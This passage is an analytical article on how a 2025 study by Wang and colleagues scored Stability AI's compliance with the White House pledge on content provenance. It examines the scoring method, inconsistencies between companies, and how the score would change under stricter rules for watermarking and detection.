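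Some of the final code's general measures could still apply to them. IPTC, which maintains a widely used standard for photo metadata, reports that signatories' terms and conditions must forbid users to deliberately remove metadata from AI-generated content. Such terms are one of the few controls a company keeps after people have downloaded its model, and Stability AI already releases Stable Diffusion 3.5 under its own licence. But the ban would have little effect on images made with that model, because its official code doesn't add any metadata.

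The European Commission also invites model developers to sign the code's section on marking, because they can make it easier for companies using their models to comply. Black Forest Labs has signed both that section and the one on labelling deepfakes. Stability AI is not on the list of signatories. Its absence breaks no law, and it doesn't show that Stability AI marks less than Black Forest Labs. Rijsbosch and colleagues tried Black Forest Labs' open FLUX.1-dev model on Hugging Face in 2025, before the code existed, and found no mark in its pictures.

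## The 2025 study that scored the pledge

Wang and colleagues scored Stability AI at 75% on the provenance pledge because, for three of their four tests, they found a public statement from the company that they considered good enough. The score doesn't measure what share of the company's images carry a mark or what share of its promises it kept.

Jennifer Wang of Brown, Kayla Huang of Harvard, and Kevin Klyman and Rishi Bommasani of Stanford wrote the study. People often attribute it to Stanford alone.

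### How the scoring worked

The researchers turned the eight White House commitments into 30 indicators, or yes-or-no tests, based on their wording. A company earned a point if its public documents showed that it had done what the indicator described. It got zero if the researchers found no documents or too little detail in them, so a zero can mean that a company did nothing or that it did the work without publishing enough to show it.

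The researchers counted only material that a company had deliberately published about itself by 31 December 2024. They excluded leaks, press reports and outside analysis, partly for fairness, so that each company could control its score by deciding what to publish. They gathered the main documents by hand and used Perplexity, an AI search service, to look for more. They did not test any images.

The study scored 16 companies on 30 indicators, for a total of 480 scores. Two of the authors independently assigned every score, citing a source and a quotation each time, and agreed on 363, or 75.6%. All four authors then discussed the other 117. Wang and colleagues call this substantial agreement, which is a little generous, because two people giving out points at random, at about the rate the study did, would agree roughly half the time. The scorers were therefore about halfway between chance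 and perfect agreement. They disagreed on about seven indicators per company on average, and the researchers attributed much of this to ambiguous wording in the commitments. A one-point gap between two companies is therefore weak evidence that one behaved better.

### What Stability AI scored

Stability AI earned 11 of the 30 points, or 36.7%, against a mean of 53.3%. (The abstract of the shorter conference version gives the mean as 54%, but its text gives 53.3%.) Adobe, Inflection, Palantir and Scale AI also scored 36.7%, and only Apple scored lower, at 13.3%. OpenAI scored highest, at 83.3%.

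Provenance was Stability AI's highest-scoring commitment. The company got no points for securing model weights, rewarding outsiders who report flaws or helping to address society's greatest challenges. The zero for securing weights is less serious than it looks, because that commitment covers proprietary and unreleased weights, and Stability AI publishes many of its own.

The four provenance indicators cover images, audio, detection tools and work with the rest of the industry. Stability AI passed the image indicator because it attached Content Credentials to the output of its API. The credentials also earned it a pass on the detection indicator, presumably because a public viewer can read them. It failed the audio indicator because the researchers found no relevant evidence.

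Stability AI also met the criterion for work with industry, which only requires a company to collaborate with others on a standard way of authenticating content. Wang and colleagues describe Stability AI as unaffiliated with C2PA, so meeting this criterion can't depend on membership. An easy criterion seems fair here, since the pledge requires little.

No indicator covers the pledge's requirement that a mark identify the service or model. Stability AI would probably have scored one more point with such an indicator, because the company later said that its API metadata gives the model's name and version.

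### Why 75% is a low score here

Fourteen of the 16 companies scored 100% on provenance. Eight of them passed by default because the researchers judged that they made no audio or image models, or that their flagship models didn't generate audio or images. Anthropic, for example, scored 100% without marking any content. These default passes helped make provenance the highest-scoring commitment, with an average of 92.2%.

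Stability AI is more usefully compared with the seven other companies that make such models. It scored 75%, while Adobe, Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI scored 100% and Apple scored zero. Apple had signed only in July 2024. It intended to label AI-generated images in their metadata, but the researchers found no evidence that it had started.

Stability AI was therefore second from bottom on either comparison, but only the audio point separated it from the top. The researchers scored that point inconsistently. Where an indicator concerned a particular model, they were supposed to judge each company by its flagship. Amazon received the audio point because its flagship, Nova, didn't produce audio. Stability AI's flagship, Stable Diffusion 3.5, doesn't produce audio either, so Stability AI would have scored 100% if the researchers had treated it the same way.

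The researchers were probably right to look beyond Stable Diffusion, since the pledge covers audio and Stability AI has audio models. The problem is that for some other companies they looked only at the flagship model.

The scores for Salesforce are also inconsistent. The summary gives it 100% on provenance, but the detailed table marks it as failing on detection tools, with no relevant evidence found. If the table is right, Salesforce's score should be 75%, the same as Stability AI's.

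### Testing the image point

The image point depends on how one reads "any" in the pledge, where companies promise to mark content made by "any of their publicly available systems within scope". In a promise, "any" normally means every, as when a shop offers to repair any bicycle it sells.

The researchers' criterion is worded almost the same as the pledge. A company passes if it develops and implements marking for visual content "created by any of their publicly available AI models". But Stability AI got the point for its API alone, so in practice the researchers read "any" as "at least one", which is much easier to satisfy than the pledge.

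The choice of flagship complicates the score because Stability AI offers Stable Diffusion 3.5 both through its API and as a download. The model passes when used through the API and fails when run at home with the official code, and a single yes-or-no score can't record both results. After the study's cutoff, the company admitted that its openly released models lack provenance, but the code for Stable Diffusion 3.5 had been public since October 2024 and had no marking step.

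The criterion also has no test of robustness, although the indicator's title includes the word "robust". The API's metadata would have earned the point even if a screenshot could easily remove it.

Wang and colleagues acknowledged being lenient where the commitments were vague. They gave credit for constructive steps that met a "minimum viable standard", even if the company also did something that worked against the commitment. Meta, for example, got the point for protecting children because it partners with two child-safety organisations, although encryption on its platforms prevents the detection of some abuse. This method is sensible for comparing 16 very different companies but poor for deciding whether one of them kept a promise, because the score leaves out conduct that counts against the company.

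### Testing the detection point

Stability AI earned two points with one piece of evidence. That could be reasonable, because signed metadata can both mark an image and let people recognise it later. But the second point requires that the company "develops tools" to verify its own content, and Stability AI did not develop the viewer.

Microsoft got its detection point in much the same way, for a public viewer that reads the Content Credentials on images from its Azure service. Adobe passed for building such a viewer. Amazon's evidence was stronger because it had a detector for the invisible watermark in images from its Titan model and a similar tool for Nova. So the researchers don't seem to have favoured Stability AI, but they gave the same point for metadata viewers as for watermark detectors, even though a watermark, unlike metadata, may survive a screenshot.

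Stability AI's mid-2024 reply to Senator Warner, which predates the cutoff, was also evidence against the detection point. The company wrote that it was still investigating ways to detect content. The study's references don't include the reply. It probably would have qualified as evidence because it came from the company, and it would have made the point hard to justify.

### The score under other rules

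Wang and colleagues acknowledge that yes-or-no scoring is "potentially reductive", and they published their reasons for each score partly so others could apply different criteria. The table shows how three changes would affect Stability AI's score: requiring marks on images from downloaded models, requiring a detection tool that works without metadata, and giving credit for audio.

| Rule | Provenance score | Overall score |
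|---|---|---|
| As published | 3 of 4 (75%) | 11 of 30 (36.7%) |
| Downloaded models must mark their images | 2 of 4 (50%) | 10 of 30 (33.3%) |
| Detection must work without metadata | 2 of 4 (50%) | 10 of 30 (33.3%) |
| Both stricter rules | 1 of 4 (25%) | 9 of 30 (30%) |
| Audio credited, no stricter rules | 4 of 4 (100%) | 12 of 30 (40%) |
| Audio credited, both stricter rules | 2 of 4 (50%) | 10 of 30 (33.3%) |

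The provenance score can range from 25% to 100% even if no one disputes what Stability AI did to its images. Only the audio change depends on new evidence. The overall score changes little because each indicator makes up only a thirtieth of it. Even with nine points, the company would be well ahead of Apple, which has four.

Stability AI might deserve credit for audio because it claims in its later transparency report that WAV files carry provenance data. That report covers the year to April 2025, so the researchers could not have used it, and their zero for audio was correct under their own rules. The zero may still be wrong as a description of 2024, because the marking could have started before the cutoff. A cautious scorer would also check whether MP3s are marked before giving the full point.

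The rule on detection is the easier of the two stricter rules to defend, because the pledge makes no exception for images that have lost their metadata. The rule on downloaded models is fair only on the broader reading of the pledge, and a reasonable scorer could reject that reading.

Half points would describe the company better than any row of the table. Stability AI might get half a point for images, because it marks those from the API but not those from downloaded models, and half a point for detection, because it works only while the metadata survives. A full point for work with industry and none for audio would bring the total to two out of four, or 50%. Half a point for WAV files would raise it to 62.5%. Both figures are rough, but either seems fairer than 75%.

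This doesn't show where Stability AI would rank under stricter rules, because the other companies would need new scores too. Adobe and Microsoft would probably lose their detection points if tools had to work without metadata, based on the evidence the study cites. Stability AI might then look less unusual, even with a lower score.

### What the study could not see

Wang and colleagues accept that a company may have kept a commitment without leaving public evidence, because most of the commitments didn't require disclosure. They still think it fair to judge such prominent public promises by what companies disclose. They also warn that their collection of documents is incomplete, since companies take pages down or bury them in their websites.

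Relying on disclosure can also make a company's score too high, because an inaccurate claim may earn a point. The study's references include Stability AI's November 2023 product announcement and its statement to the Senate the same month. Both described an invisible watermark on API images, but by mid-2024 the company said it was still investigating one. The discrepancy didn't affect the image score, because Content Credentials were enough to pass. But if the pledge had required a watermark, Stability AI could have earned the point with a claim that its later reply put in doubt.

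Wang and colleagues name eight companies that had publicly discussed how they were carrying out the commitments, and Stability AI is not one of them. They single out Anthropic's web page as a model for others. The page lists each of the company's commitments beside the action it has taken. They also suggest that companies publish a report six months after making commitments like these. Stability AI's report would have been due in March 2024 and could have shown whether the API still had an invisible watermark.

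The researchers posted the study on 11 August 2025 and revised it on 24 September. The revision did not change any of Stability AI's scores or the reasons for them.

### Other outside assessments

Few other people have checked Stability AI's promises on provenance. According to Wang and colleagues, the most thorough earlier review of the White House commitments was a 2024 article by Melissa Heikkilä in *MIT Technology Review*. She contacted only the seven companies that had signed in July 2023, so the article did not cover Stability AI.

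The Brennan Center's 2025 review covered Stability AI, but only its promises under the 2024 elections accord. Unlike a single score, the review gives the company's replies from two different dates. Its account of the mid-2024 reply is better evidence on detection than the point in the 2025 study's score.

Unlike either of these reviews, Rijsbosch and colleagues examined actual images. Wang and colleagues' rules would have excluded these findings as outside analysis, regardless of when they were published. But the lack of C2PA data on images from DreamStudio is a good reason not to assume that a point awarded for the API applies to everything Stability AI hosts.
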